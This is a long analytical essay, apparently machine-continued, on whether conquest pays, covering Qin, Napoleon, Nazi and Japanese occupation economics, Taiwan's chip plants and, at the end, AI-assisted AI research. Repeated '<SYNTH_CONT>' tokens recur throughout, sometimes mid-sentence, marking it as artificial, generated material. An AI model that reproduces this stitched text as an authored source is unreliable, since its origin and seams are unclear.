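Rome demanded soldiers rather than taxes from most of the Italian communities it defeated, so each victory enlarged its army for the next war. Rome also sometimes benefited when other states tried to balance against nearer threats. In 201–200 BC, Rhodes, Pergamon and other Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, and Rome eventually ruled them all.

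Eight cases are a small sample, and historians may know more about systems that ended in empire because empires keep records. Even so, the evidence is hard to reconcile with a law of balancing. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books on the theory, concludes that the evidence is inconsistent with the stronger versions, although it might be consistent with a weaker one.

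### Qin and Napoleon

China had seven major states in the fourth century BC and only one by 221 BC. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Hui asks why this happened in China but not in Europe between 1495 and 1815. For three centuries the two systems looked alike. Five Chinese states tried to dominate the others, and all failed.

From 356 BC, the western state of Qin reformed its government. It gave land to all registered men and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. It introduced universal conscription and replaced nobles with appointed officials, whose authority reached down to individual households. In the previous three centuries, Qin had started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of them.

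Qin's conquests helped it conquer more. It took nearby land first and used it as a base to supply armies farther east, which made the next campaign easier. Its neighbors already had working administrations, so Qin could turn each defeated state into prefectures and counties. By 257 BC it held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it.

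The other six states rarely united against Qin. Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars, while the six states attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars of the period. Qin also worked to keep them from uniting. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of land for abandoning an alliance, then handed over only 6. After an alliance defeated Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials to spread a rumor that got the allied commander dismissed.

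European kings built larger armies by hiring mercenaries, whom they paid by borrowing against future taxes and selling public offices. These methods raised money quickly but left later governments with less revenue and control. Hui argues that France and the Habsburgs could not mobilize their own populations properly, so they had little hope of making conquered ones pay.

The French Revolution brought conscription, national taxation and direct rule, and Napoleon profited from his conquests for a time. But he relied on allies for half of the 600,000 troops he raised to invade Russia in 1812, and several of those allies later changed sides. Qin had raised the same number from its own population to conquer Chu, although France may have had more people than all the Chinese states combined.

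Van Evera argues that mountains and seas made conquest harder in Europe. Hui replies that Qin also had to cross mountain ranges and large rivers. She makes a good case that administration matters, but her comparison cannot show how much, because the Chinese and European systems also differed in other ways. Qin slaughtered defeated armies so that its rivals could not recover, which European states did not do to one another. Qin also made its reforms before most of its conquests, so domestic sources accounted for much of its growing strength.

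### Extracting wealth from industrial countries

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial societies. He tested whether nationalism and industry had made this kind of expansion impossible, since a modern population may hate its occupiers and a factory is harder to run by force than a farm. His cases were Germany's occupations in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe.

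Liberman compares how heavily a conqueror exploits an occupied economy with how heavily it mobilizes its own. If a state puts 60 percent of its own output into a war and obtains 30 percent of an occupied country's output, each unit of the occupied country's output contributes half as much as a unit of its own. Liberman concludes that counting a conquered economy as worth half of a committed ally's would be a conservative estimate.

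He calls this measure cumulativity, but it covers only the first step in Van Evera's argument. A conqueror might extract a large sum and spend it on palaces, or lose it in the next war. To show that conquest paid for further conquest, a historian also has to trace what happened to the money.

Liberman's cases suggest four conditions for success:

- The conquered economy is developed enough to produce a large surplus.
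- The conqueror is willing to use as much repression as it takes.
- It does not sacrifice revenue to other political aims.
- It expects to stay long enough for its methods to pay off.

The first condition contradicts the usual view of nationalism. People in a rich country have more to lose by resisting, and modern administration and communications give the occupier more ways to control them. Workers may hate the occupier and still go to work, because they need wages and food.

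The other conditions help explain the disappointments. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, the German government supported workers who refused to cooperate, and coal deliveries collapsed. Deliveries recovered after Germany ended passive resistance that September. Japan spent decades building railways and heavy industry in Korea and Manchuria, which made sense only if Japan expected to stay. The Soviet Union took factories and reparations from Eastern Europe after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling its satellites oil below the world price to help keep them stable.

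### What Germany took

The most detailed accounts are of Germany's occupation of Europe from 1940 to 1944. In *Paying for Hitler's War*, Scherner and White (2016) argue that Germany could not have fought a long war on several fronts without what it obtained from other countries. Foreign funds covered between a quarter and a third of its war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth.

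The Germans usually paid the firms that supplied them, but they took the money from the occupied countries' treasuries and central banks. A Dutch manufacturer could therefore profit from a German order while the Dutch public bore the cost. This gave businesses a reason to keep producing, which simple looting would not have done.

Amounts varied greatly from place to place. Klemann, in *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe* (2020), gives these contributions per head for the war years up to the end of 1944:

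| Territory | Reichsmarks per head |
|---|---|
| Norway | 2,379 |
| Netherlands | 1,667 |
| Western Europe, average | 1,170 |
| France | 955 |
| Balkans | 420 |
| Eastern Europe | 90 |

These figures are gross, so they do not subtract the costs of occupation. Norway's is high partly because the country had to support a very large German garrison, which was itself one of those costs.

Klemann estimates that the occupied countries of Western Europe would have supplied about 40 percent of what Germany needed for the war if Germany had exploited them as heavily as its own economy. They actually provided about four-fifths of a total contribution that covered roughly a quarter of Germany's war expenses, or about 20 percent. This is about half of the 40 percent, which is close to Liberman's rule of thumb.

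France made the largest payments. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Germany first demanded 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than German officials could find ways to spend. The charge fell to 300 million in 1941 and rose to 500 million by 1943. France transferred nearly 20 percent of its GDP in 1940, although the occupation began only mid-year, and well over a third in both 1941 and 1942.

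Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008), in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, used a model of economic growth to estimate what these payments cost the French. They describe their results as a lower bound. A related working paper, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, estimates the burden at a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. Wage and price controls and the drafting of French workers to Germany added to the burden.

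Some of this money paid for further conquest. Scherner and White cite research showing that Germany spent a considerable share of the French payments on its war against the Soviet Union, not on occupying France. Countries that Germany occupied or influenced also supplied or paid for between a quarter and a third of its munitions and materials.

### Subtracting the costs

Falling output accounts for part of the transfer discount. If a conqueror takes a third of what an occupied country produces and output falls by 14 percent, the conqueror gets about 29 percent of what the country used to produce. If output falls by half, the conqueror gets about 17 percent.

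These declines are realistic. Klemann estimates that Dutch economic activity fell by about 14 percent at its lowest point, after allowing for secret production. Dutch industrial capacity was higher in 1945 than in 1940. In France, legal activity fell by about half, although the black market made up for some of that. The main cause was a shortage of coal and raw materials, not sabotage. German officials kept these supplies for German factories, even though French factories could have used them to make goods for Germany.

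Harsher methods could also reduce the yield from conquest. From 1942 Germany forced young men from Western Europe to work in its factories, and for each man it took, two others went into hiding. Klemann thinks the occupied economies lost much more from this than Germany gained.

In Eastern Europe the Germans seized what they needed and destroyed much of what their enemies might use. Combat, genocide and the hardships of occupation killed about 14 percent of the prewar population. Half of the people under German occupation lived there, but they provided only a tenth of the contributions. In *Business History meets... Hein Klemann*, an interview by the Dutch research institute ERIM, Klemann says that the Soviet Union supplied Germany with more goods as a neutral trading partner than under occupation.

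He even doubts that occupying Western Europe was worthwhile, because Germany might have gained at least as much by employing more German women. That comparison is demanding, since Germany could in principle have done both. But it reveals an omission in Liberman's measure, which should subtract from the gains of conquest what the conqueror could have obtained by trading and what its soldiers and workers could have produced elsewhere.

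Conquest also brought Germany new enemies. By the end of 1941, it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which together could produce far more weapons than Germany and all its conquests. Western Europe's industry was therefore cumulative for Germany, but not strongly so.

### Kaysen and Brooks

In *Is War Obsolete?* (1990), the economist Carl Kaysen argued that the returns to war had been falling since the Industrial Revolution. He accepted that war could be profitable in farming societies. In a passage Hui quotes, he noted that victory brought land and the people who worked it, which added directly to the winner's power. Industrial wealth depends more on skills, organization and trade. War destroys much of that wealth, and a nationalist population makes the rest expensive to control.

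Kaysen therefore disputes Liberman's first condition, that economic development makes a country a better target. The German figures are strong evidence against his objection, since occupied Western Europe yielded thirteen times as much per head as the much poorer East. Germany also treated the two regions very differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is hard to argue from these figures that factories were useless to an occupier.

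Kaysen has a better case on the cost of the war, which Liberman's measure does not include. An occupier that extracts 20 percent of a country's annual output for four years gets 80 percent of one year's output in total. A long war could easily cost more than that, though a short one might not. France fell in six weeks, but Germany's war in the Soviet Union lasted almost four years and ended in Germany's defeat. Liberman could therefore be right about the income from conquest, and Kaysen about the net return after the cost of the war.

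The political scientist Stephen Brooks raised a newer problem in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999). Companies now make complex products in stages spread across many countries, so an invader may capture one stage without the others. Foreign investors are likely to leave or stay away. Knowledge-based industries also depend on people who can move abroad and who work best when they are free to exchange ideas. Brooks concludes that conquering the most advanced economies now brings much less than it used to.

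Brooks disputes two of Liberman's conditions. Development no longer guarantees a surplus that an occupier can use, because much of what makes the economy productive lies outside the country's borders. Ruthlessness may also backfire in knowledge-based production, as Van Evera argued, because a guard can check whether a miner has dug enough coal but not whether an engineer is withholding a good idea.

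Some history supports Liberman here. The Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and had him design a bomber as a prisoner, so coercion can produce advanced work, at least for a time. An occupier might also keep trading with countries that need the captured industry's products. But Liberman's last case ended in 1989, before global supply chains spread as far as they have today, so his evidence doesn't show whether the same methods would work on the industries Brooks had in mind.

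Brooks limits his conclusion to the richest economies. An oil field needs fewer skilled workers than a software company, and an occupier can sell crude oil without relying on innovation.

### Smaller seizures since 1945

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and seized its oil, a cumulative power resource. Together the two countries held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves. A large US-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells, which denied Kuwait the oil without benefiting Iraq.

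Attempts to take over a whole country have become rare. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman used new data to study what replaced them. Before 1945, attackers often began a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

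Altman found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. He concludes that the main constraint is on aggression likely to start a war, not on taking territory as such. If so, the decline of large conquests does not prove that they stopped being profitable. Governments may still want industrial regions but think the war would do them too much harm.

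The smaller seizures could rarely provide the resources for others, although some of the places may be useful as bases. A series of such seizures could improve a state's position, much as Qin's nearby gains did, but each would have to be small enough not to provoke a strong response.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after Altman's study, was a return to large-scale conquest. It also showed how an attacker can destroy a territory's resources while capturing it. Russian forces took Mariupol in May 2022 after a siege that wrecked Azovstal, one of Europe's largest steelworks. Steel had been part of the city's value, but the wrecked plant could not supply Russia's next campaign.

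### Taiwan's chip plants

Many governments would value Taiwan's chip plants more than a steelworks. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those in most of the leading AI systems. If China captured the plants in working order, it could gain computing power and deprive the United States of it.

Taiwan looks like a promising target under Liberman's conditions. It is rich and densely populated, its people would find it hard to leave after an invasion, and China would probably expect to stay for good. But Brooks's objections are especially strong here because Taiwan's chip plants cannot run for long without foreign help.

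TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and they need regular maintenance and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The defenders might therefore be able to stop production without damaging the buildings.

The plants also need very pure chemicals, many of them from Japan, and a steady supply of electricity, and Taiwan imports more than 90 percent of its energy. Making a chip takes about three months and hundreds of steps, so an interruption can ruin weeks of work. China could restore the fuel supply after a victory but could not easily replace the Japanese chemicals.

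Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion of Taiwan would make the company's plants inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had an interest in saying so, since an invader who believed him would have less reason to attack. But the dependence is real, and the machines and chemicals these suppliers provide are difficult to replace at any price.

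How engineers would behave is harder to predict. Some would leave before an invasion if they had enough warning. Liberman's evidence suggests that many of the rest would work, particularly if their families needed the income. Sabotage would be easy in a plant where a trace of contamination can spoil a batch, and an occupier would struggle to tell it from an accident. But in occupied France, coal shortages reduced output more than sabotage did, and shortages of parts and chemicals could also reduce output more than sabotage in Taiwan.

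The plants need all of these inputs at once, whereas each captured truck is useful on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the machines survived, half of the engineers came to work, and the occupier could find only 10 percent of the usual supply of one essential chemical. Output could not rise much above 10 percent of its usual level, and it would be zero if ASML had disabled the machines. A conqueror might therefore capture most of a plant and gain almost none of its production.

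An invader would probably do better with Taiwan's older plants, which make less advanced chips on equipment that Chinese companies already know how to run. It could also take lithography machines apart to learn how they work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. The machine had not yet made a working chip. The official target for that was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If China learned to make its own machines and chemicals, Taiwan's plants and engineers would become much more useful to it.

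By then, a smaller share of the most advanced production might be in Taiwan. TSMC said in March 2025 that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. The next month it said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona.

For at least a few years after an invasion, China should expect captured plants to produce few or none of the most advanced chips. It might still want to deprive the United States of those chips. But Chinese companies buy Taiwanese chips too, so both countries would lose, and which lost more would depend on their alternatives. The Arizona plants improve the American position every year, if they can keep running without engineers and supplies from Taiwan.

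## Did Germany and Japan expand because they thought resources were cumulative?

German and Japanese leaders of the 1930s left many records of what they expected to gain from war. Both countries ended up fighting much stronger enemies. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Van Evera uses both cases to show why a weak state may attack a stronger one. If conquest looks easy, the weak state may hope to become strong by seizing rich territory.

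German and Japanese leaders wanted autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, especially in food, fuel and raw materials. A state can want autarky without believing that resources are cumulative, and it could then stop expanding once it had enough grain and oil to avoid depending on its enemies. If it also thinks its gains compound, it wants the oil partly to fuel the next campaign. Leaders in both countries argued for expansion on both grounds, often together.

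### Germany from the blockade to the Second Book

Before 1914, Germany imported between a fifth and a third of its food. During the First World War, the British navy cut off most of Germany's overseas supplies, and after a poor potato harvest many Germans spent the winter of 1916–17 eating turnips. Estimates of civilian deaths from hunger and related disease range from about 400,000 to more than 700,000. In 1918 Germany occupied Ukraine, which had promised a million tons of grain, but Germany received only a small fraction of it. Many German nationalists still concluded that the country needed farmland in the east, where no navy could blockade it.

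Hitler took up this idea early, calling in *Mein Kampf, Volume 2* (1926) for the conquest of "living space" in Eastern Europe. In *Zweites Buch* (Second Book, 1928), a sequel he never published, he argued that trade could not replace conquest because more countries were industrializing and Germany would face more competitors for the same export markets. He saw the United States as the most dangerous competitor because its large territory and home market let its factories make goods such as cars more cheaply than European factories could.

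The economic historian Adam Tooze puts this fear of America near the center of *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Interwar Germany was much poorer than the United States, and millions of Germans still worked on small farms. In Tooze's account, Hitler thought Germany could match American power only by conquering a continent-sized territory of its own in the east, which would give it the means for a later contest with the United States.

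Hitler wrote the Second Book before the Depression, while German trade was recovering. Between 1929 and 1932, world trade lost about two-thirds of its value, and German exports fell from about 13.5 billion Reichsmarks to 5.7 billion. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and Britain began favoring trade within its empire in 1932. These events made Hitler's argument more persuasive to other Germans and helped bring him to power, but he had already held the view for years.

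### The Four-Year Plan and the Hossbach conference

In 1938 Germany still imported about 70 percent of its oil and two-thirds of its iron ore. It produced more than 80 percent of its food but imported over 40 percent of its fats. Rearmament made these shortages worse, because arms factories needed imported metals, which left little foreign currency for food.

Hitler gave his answer in a secret memorandum that became the basis of the Four-Year Plan, *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky* (1936). Germany could not feed itself, he wrote, and the only lasting solution was to extend its living space or its sources of raw materials and food. Until then, it should become self-sufficient wherever it could, whatever the cost. He wanted German mills to use domestic iron ore, although it contained only 26 percent iron and Swedish ore contained 45 percent. He complained that four years had gone to waste:

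| Product | German output in 1936, according to Hitler | What he thought it could already have been |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 700,000–800,000 tons | 3 million tons |
| Rubber | A few thousand tons | 70,000–80,000 tons |
| Iron ore | 7 million tons | 20–25 million tons |

Hitler sought self-sufficiency at home to make conquest possible. He rejected making fewer weapons and stockpiling raw materials, because he thought no country could store enough for a war lasting more than about a year. He wanted synthetic fuel within 18 months, and an army and economy ready for war within four years. Domestic factories would supply the army until it captured better sources.

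On November 5, 1937, Hitler told his foreign minister and military chiefs why he thought Germany had to use force. His adjutant, Hossbach, wrote up the discussion five days later in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937). Hitler said that Germany could be self-sufficient in coal but not in copper, tin or, above all, food. He thought Germany could not rely on imports or overseas colonies because Britain controlled the sea routes, so he wanted land in Europe and asked where Germany could make "the greatest gain at the lowest cost".

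Hitler's answer was to take Austria and Czechoslovakia, and he argued explicitly that this would help Germany in later wars. The two countries would provide food for five or six million people if Germany forced three million of their inhabitants to leave. Taking them would also shorten Germany's borders, free troops for other uses, and allow Germany to raise about 12 new divisions, one for every million inhabitants. With Czechoslovakia gone, Germany would have less to fear on its flank in a war with France, and Poland would be more likely to stay neutral.

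Events soon seemed to prove him right. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and gained gold and foreign currency worth far more than its own central bank's published reserves. A year later it controlled the Czech lands and their weapons.

Hitler also said that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its weapons would become obsolete and its rivals were rearming.

The record calls for caution because Hitler had reasons to tailor his account of his plans to his audience. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War*, explain that the military chiefs had pressed for the meeting because a steel shortage was delaying rearmament. Two of them, Blomberg and Fritsch, repeatedly warned that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. According to Hossbach, Hitler replied that he was convinced Britain would stay out and therefore doubted that France would attack. His plan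 thus depended on other states failing to balance against Germany.

### Japan's total-war officers

The Japanese army had modeled itself on Germany's, so it studied Germany's defeat closely. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart says that Japanese officers still considered the German army the best of the war. They blamed the defeat on Germany's need for imports that the British navy could stop. Japan was even more exposed. Its main exports in 1920 were silk and salmon, and it imported 90 percent of its petroleum, mostly from the United States, which the Japanese navy regarded as its main enemy.

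During the First World War, an officer named Koiso Kuniaki toured Japan and China and translated a study of Germany's attempts at autarky. According to *Japan Prepares for Total War* (Barnhart 1987), Koiso concluded that Japan and its colonies could not supply a modern war, so Japan had to control richer territories such as China. He also wanted a plan for mobilizing the whole economy. By 1929 every ministry had to estimate its needs for two years of total war. That summer, officials held a ten-day exercise around Osaka and Kyoto in which officers took over civilian factories and measured their output of goods ranging from aspirin to fuel oil.

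The navy's main concern was oil. By the end of 1926, the navy had stored more than 1.5 million tons. It also drew oil from northern Sakhalin and paid for experiments in making it from shale and coal, but Barnhart finds that these sources fell far short of the navy's needs.

Ishiwara Kanji, a staff officer in Manchuria, expected a final war between the West and an East Asia led by Japan, a belief he took partly from Buddhist prophecy. 500 Yojanas' *Gen. Ishiwara's Violent Millennialist Vision* recounts that he thought Japan had to prepare by using the resources of Manchuria and China. He came close to defining a cumulative resource when he argued in the late 1920s that war could feed war, because an army could live off the revenue of the territory it occupied.

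On September 18, 1931, Ishiwara and other officers staged an explosion on a Japanese-run railway near Mukden and used it as a pretext to seize Manchuria. The region had coal and large deposits of iron ore, and Japan turned it into a puppet state, Manchukuo, in 1932. Barnhart describes Manchukuo as the army's laboratory, where officers could try out the economic controls that Japan's parliament resisted at home.

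A five-year plan launched in 1937 set targets for Manchukuo's production of steel, coal, synthetic fuel, vehicles and aircraft. Pig iron output more than doubled by 1943. But new mines and mills needed Japanese machinery and money for years before they could repay the investment. Japan also found no oil fields in Manchuria, although Chinese geologists discovered one of the world's largest there, at Daqing, in 1959.

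In July 1937, a skirmish near Beijing grew into a war between Japan and China. Barnhart shows that the officers most committed to economic self-sufficiency opposed escalation because they thought a war would jeopardize their industrial plans and perhaps the territory they had already won. Other leaders overruled them. Ishiwara lost his place on the General Staff that year. According to the intellectual historian Thomas Furse, Ishiwara took this to mean that Japan would lose the coming war with the United States.

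Japan's case complicates Van Evera's hypothesis. Belief in cumulative resources encouraged officers like Ishiwara to seize Manchuria in 1931, but it also encouraged them to avoid a larger war in 1937, because new factories need time to become productive.

### The oil embargo and the decision of 1941

The war in China used up supplies that Japan could replace only with imports. The naval policy group CIMSEC reports that Japan's annual oil consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to more than 32 million in 1941. About 80 percent of Japan's oil in the 1930s came from the United States, according to Lehmann (2009). Japan had stockpiled around 54 million barrels, enough for about 20 months at the 1941 rate.

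In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could threaten British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on July 26, and Britain and the Dutch supported him. Without dollars, Japan could not buy American oil, so the freeze worked as an embargo.

Japan's leaders could now estimate when their oil would run out. Morton reports in *Japan's Decision for War* that Admiral Nagano told the emperor the navy had enough oil for a year and a half of fighting. The head of the Planning Board thought the blockade would make Japan collapse within two years. In November, Prime Minister Tojo told an imperial conference he feared Japan would become a third-class nation in two or three years if it did nothing.

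The Dutch East Indies produced about 60 million barrels of oil a year, almost twice what Japan used. Japanese planners decided to seize the islands along with Malaya and the Philippines, and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere. They would then defend a ring of bases around the new territories, and had no plan to invade the United States. Morton writes that they thought the captured supplies would let them fight a defensive war indefinitely, and so keep what they had conquered.

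The political scientist Scott Sagan concludes in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), as quoted by HistoryNet, that Japan's decision to go to war with the United States "appears to have been rational". He means that Japan's leaders weighed the alternatives against a consistent set of aims, though many people have called the decision irrational. The leaders could submit to American demands, let their oil run out, or start a war they knew they might lose.

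American officials misjudged how Japan would respond to an oil embargo. A U.S. State Department memorandum argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies. The embargo cut Japan's resources, but it also made the Indies much more valuable to Japan and gave it a deadline for acting.

### Trade, race and domestic politics

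Three other explanations could account for much of this evidence: leaders expected to lose access to trade, they held racial beliefs that required conquest, or powerful groups at home pushed them to expand. Each implies that a different change would have stopped the expansion.

| If the main cause was | Leaders should have stopped expanding when |
|---|---|
| Belief in cumulativity | they learned that new territory would cost more strength than it added |
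| Expected loss of trade | they received a credible promise of long-term access to imports and markets |
| Racial ideology | they had the land they wanted and had removed its inhabitants, whatever they could buy abroad |
| Domestic coalitions | different groups took power, even if the country's resources stayed the same |

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that states that depend on trade rarely choose war if they expect trade to continue, but become more willing to fight if they expect to lose it, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book. This explains why Germany and Japan chose war in the late 1930s even though they had depended more on imports in the 1920s, which dependence alone cannot explain.

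Copeland's theory that fear of losing trade leads states to expand explains Japan's attack on the Indies well, but it explains less well why Japan stayed in China. In November 1941, Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if the United States would sell it oil and help it obtain resources from the Indies. That suggests Japan would have accepted trade with the Indies instead of conquering them. But the United States also wanted Japan to leave China, and Tojo had refused to make concessions there even to avoid a war.

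The theory fits Hitler less well, because he had rejected dependence on trade in 1928. In March 1938, the British ambassador offered to discuss colonies in Africa, and Hitler replied that the question could wait for years. Germany was still receiving Soviet grain and oil when it attacked the Soviet Union in 1941. Copeland's defenders could say that Hitler expected Stalin to cut off those supplies eventually. But if he would have distrusted any supplier, no trading partner could have reassured him.

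Hitler's racial aims explain Germany's expansion better than a belief that resources were cumulative. He opened the 1937 conference by saying that German policy aimed to preserve and enlarge the "racial community", and he wanted farmland without the people who lived on it. The land he most wanted was in the east, although Western Europe's factories turned out to be far more useful to the German war effort. Germany also murdered Jewish workers whom its arms factories needed, which a government interested only in accumulating power would not have done.

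Hitler's racial motives are hard to separate from his belief that resources were cumulative. He thought that more land would support more Germans, who would provide more soldiers and settlers for further expansion. Tooze likewise treats Hitler's economic and racial ideas as parts of one worldview. The best evidence for separating the two is what Germany did when they conflicted. It murdered workers it needed, which suggests that race often came first.

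In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that states expand too far when a few narrow interest groups share control. Each group supports the others' projects in return for support for its own, and together they take on more than any of them wanted alone. They then justify this expansion to the public with strategic myths, including the claim that gains and losses are cumulative. If he is right, belief in cumulativity may be as much a result of expansionist politics as a cause of it.

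Japan fits this account well. The army mainly wanted to expand in China and the navy looked south, and the government's 1936 program included both aims. In August 1941, the two services disagreed about how to reach the Indies. Morton writes that they chose to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same time, despite the risk of dispersing their forces, because only this plan reconciled their views. Barnhart's book traces Japan's search for self-sufficiency, but he concludes that the rivalry between the army and navy did far more to cause the war than Japan's economic condition or American pressure.

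The oil figures did not determine what Japan's leaders chose either. In the summer of 1941, Nagano used them to argue for abandoning the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with the United States. By late September, he and the army chief of staff cited the same shortage as a reason for a quick decision on war. Between those two appeals, the government had agreed to prepare for war if diplomacy failed, while still refusing to give up its position in China.

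Germany fits Snyder's theory less well. In the Nuremberg records at the Mazal Library, Albert Speer says Hitler told him in 1944 that he had written the 1936 memorandum because German business and the economics ministry opposed large-scale plans. Some industrialists gained from the Four-Year Plan, including Carl Krauch of the chemical company IG Farben, who helped run the plan. But if Speer's account is accurate, Hitler had to push the plan through despite opposition from much of the industry that was supposed to benefit.

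Belief in cumulativity probably mattered in both countries. It helps explain which countries Hitler chose to attack first, while his racial aims better explain why he wanted an eastern empire. In Japan, it was a strong motive for seizing Manchuria. But by 1941 the government was mainly trying to keep what it already had, and rivalry at home had ruled out the least damaging way to do that, which was to leave China.

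Some evidence would help distinguish the explanations. If Japanese planners had become willing to leave Manchuria when its factories proved expensive, that would favor cumulativity over domestic politics. If Hitler had lost interest in the east after securing food elsewhere, that would count against the racial explanation. Neither happened, but these cases don't test the explanations well, because Manchuria's output was still growing and Germany never had a food supply that Hitler considered safe.

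### New needs and new enemies

After 1937, each Japanese conquest created needs that the next was supposed to meet, much as in Britain's search for buffers around India. Between 1936 and 1941, the army grew from 20 divisions to about 50, but it needed most of them to garrison China, Manchuria and other places. Morton notes that Japan could spare only 11 of its 51 divisions for the campaign on which its oil supply depended.

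That campaign succeeded within months, and Japanese engineers got many of the oil wells working again. But Japan still had to ship the oil home, and American submarines and aircraft sank its tankers. Less than a third of the region's 1943 output reached Japan, and by 1945 almost none did.

Germany had a similar problem in Western Europe. France, the Netherlands, Norway and their neighbors had imported oil, animal feed and other supplies from overseas, and the British blockade now cut them off too. Tooze emphasizes how much this worsened the shortages that held down their output.

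Hitler looked for the missing oil farther east. In June 1942, he told his generals that he would have to end the war if he did not capture the oil of Maikop and Grozny. Soviet forces wrecked the Maikop wells before the Germans arrived, and the German army never reached Grozny.

Expansion also frightened countries that had so far stayed out of the fighting. According to Barnhart, State Department officials who specialized in Europe were willing to leave Japan alone in the 1930s. They worried far more about Germany, because they thought it might be able to conquer the United States with the combined resources of Europe. Expansion appealed to Hitler for much the same reason, since Germany could use the resources it conquered to conquer more.

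Sanctions meant to restrain aggressors could make the problem worse. The League of Nations required its members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in violation of its rules, and it imposed limited sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia. In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, the historian Nicholas Mulder discusses the desire for "raw materials freedom" and a "temporal claustrophobia" that drove states to war. A government that feared sanctions had a reason to seize supplies from abroad, which gave other governments a reason to impose sanctions. This is a security dilemma in trade, although Germany and Japan were not innocent participants.

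### Growth without empires

After 1945, Germany and Japan had much less territory than before the war. Germany lost about a quarter of the land it had held in 1937. Japan lost more than 40 percent of its formal empire, as well as Manchuria. Yet from 1950 to 1973, income per person roughly tripled in West Germany, growing about 5 percent a year, and rose almost sixfold in Japan, growing about 8 percent a year.

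West Germany is an especially direct test of Hitler's claim that Germans needed more space. Millions of refugees arrived from the east, and by 1950 the country had about 200 people per square kilometer, compared with about 150 in prewar Germany. Yet within a few years it was short of labor, and in 1955 it began recruiting workers from Italy.

Neither country achieved this through autarky. By 1973 Japan imported more than 99 percent of its oil, a higher share than before the war. Its companies paid for the oil by exporting ships, steel, cars and electronics, and did not need to control the places it came from.

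But this growth happened under conditions that neither country had in the 1930s. The United States opened its market and supported agreements to lower tariffs, which West Germany joined in 1951 and Japan in 1955. American forces defended both countries, and the American navy protected the sea routes they relied on, so Japan could keep its military spending to about 1 percent of its output. Both countries also had factories to rebuild and foreign technology to copy, so they would probably have grown quickly for a time even without this American support.

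Their success shows that they did not need empires to become rich, but not that they could have had the same security in 1932, when other countries were raising tariffs and no ally guaranteed their supplies. However, their own aggression destroyed much of the trade they feared losing. The United States kept selling Japan oil for four years after Japan invaded China and stopped only when Japan moved into southern Indochina.

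Japan faced another threat to its oil in 1973, when Arab producers cut their exports to pressure countries that supported Israel. That November, the Japanese government called on Israel to withdraw from the territories it had occupied in 1967, and in December the Arab producers exempted Japan from further cuts. Japan's economy shrank slightly in 1974 and then grew again.

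## Can AI speed up AI research enough to stretch a lead?

After 1945, West Germany and Japan caught up with richer countries partly by copying their technology. Most technologies do little to help their owner stay ahead of imitators. A jet engine, for example, can't help design a better one. AI might help much more, because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI models can already do some of each.

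### How the loop works

One trip around the loop has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would help a model learn faster.
2. The current model writes the code, starts small training runs and reads the results.
3. Some of the changes work. They raise **algorithmic efficiency**, which means that the developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.
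4. The developer trains a new model with the improved methods and gets a more capable one for the same compute.
5. The new model takes over step 2, and does some of the work that researchers used to do themselves.

AI developers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI speeding up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it with the tools economists use to study growth. According to the paper, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Recursive self-improvement matters if AI can make such improvements come faster.

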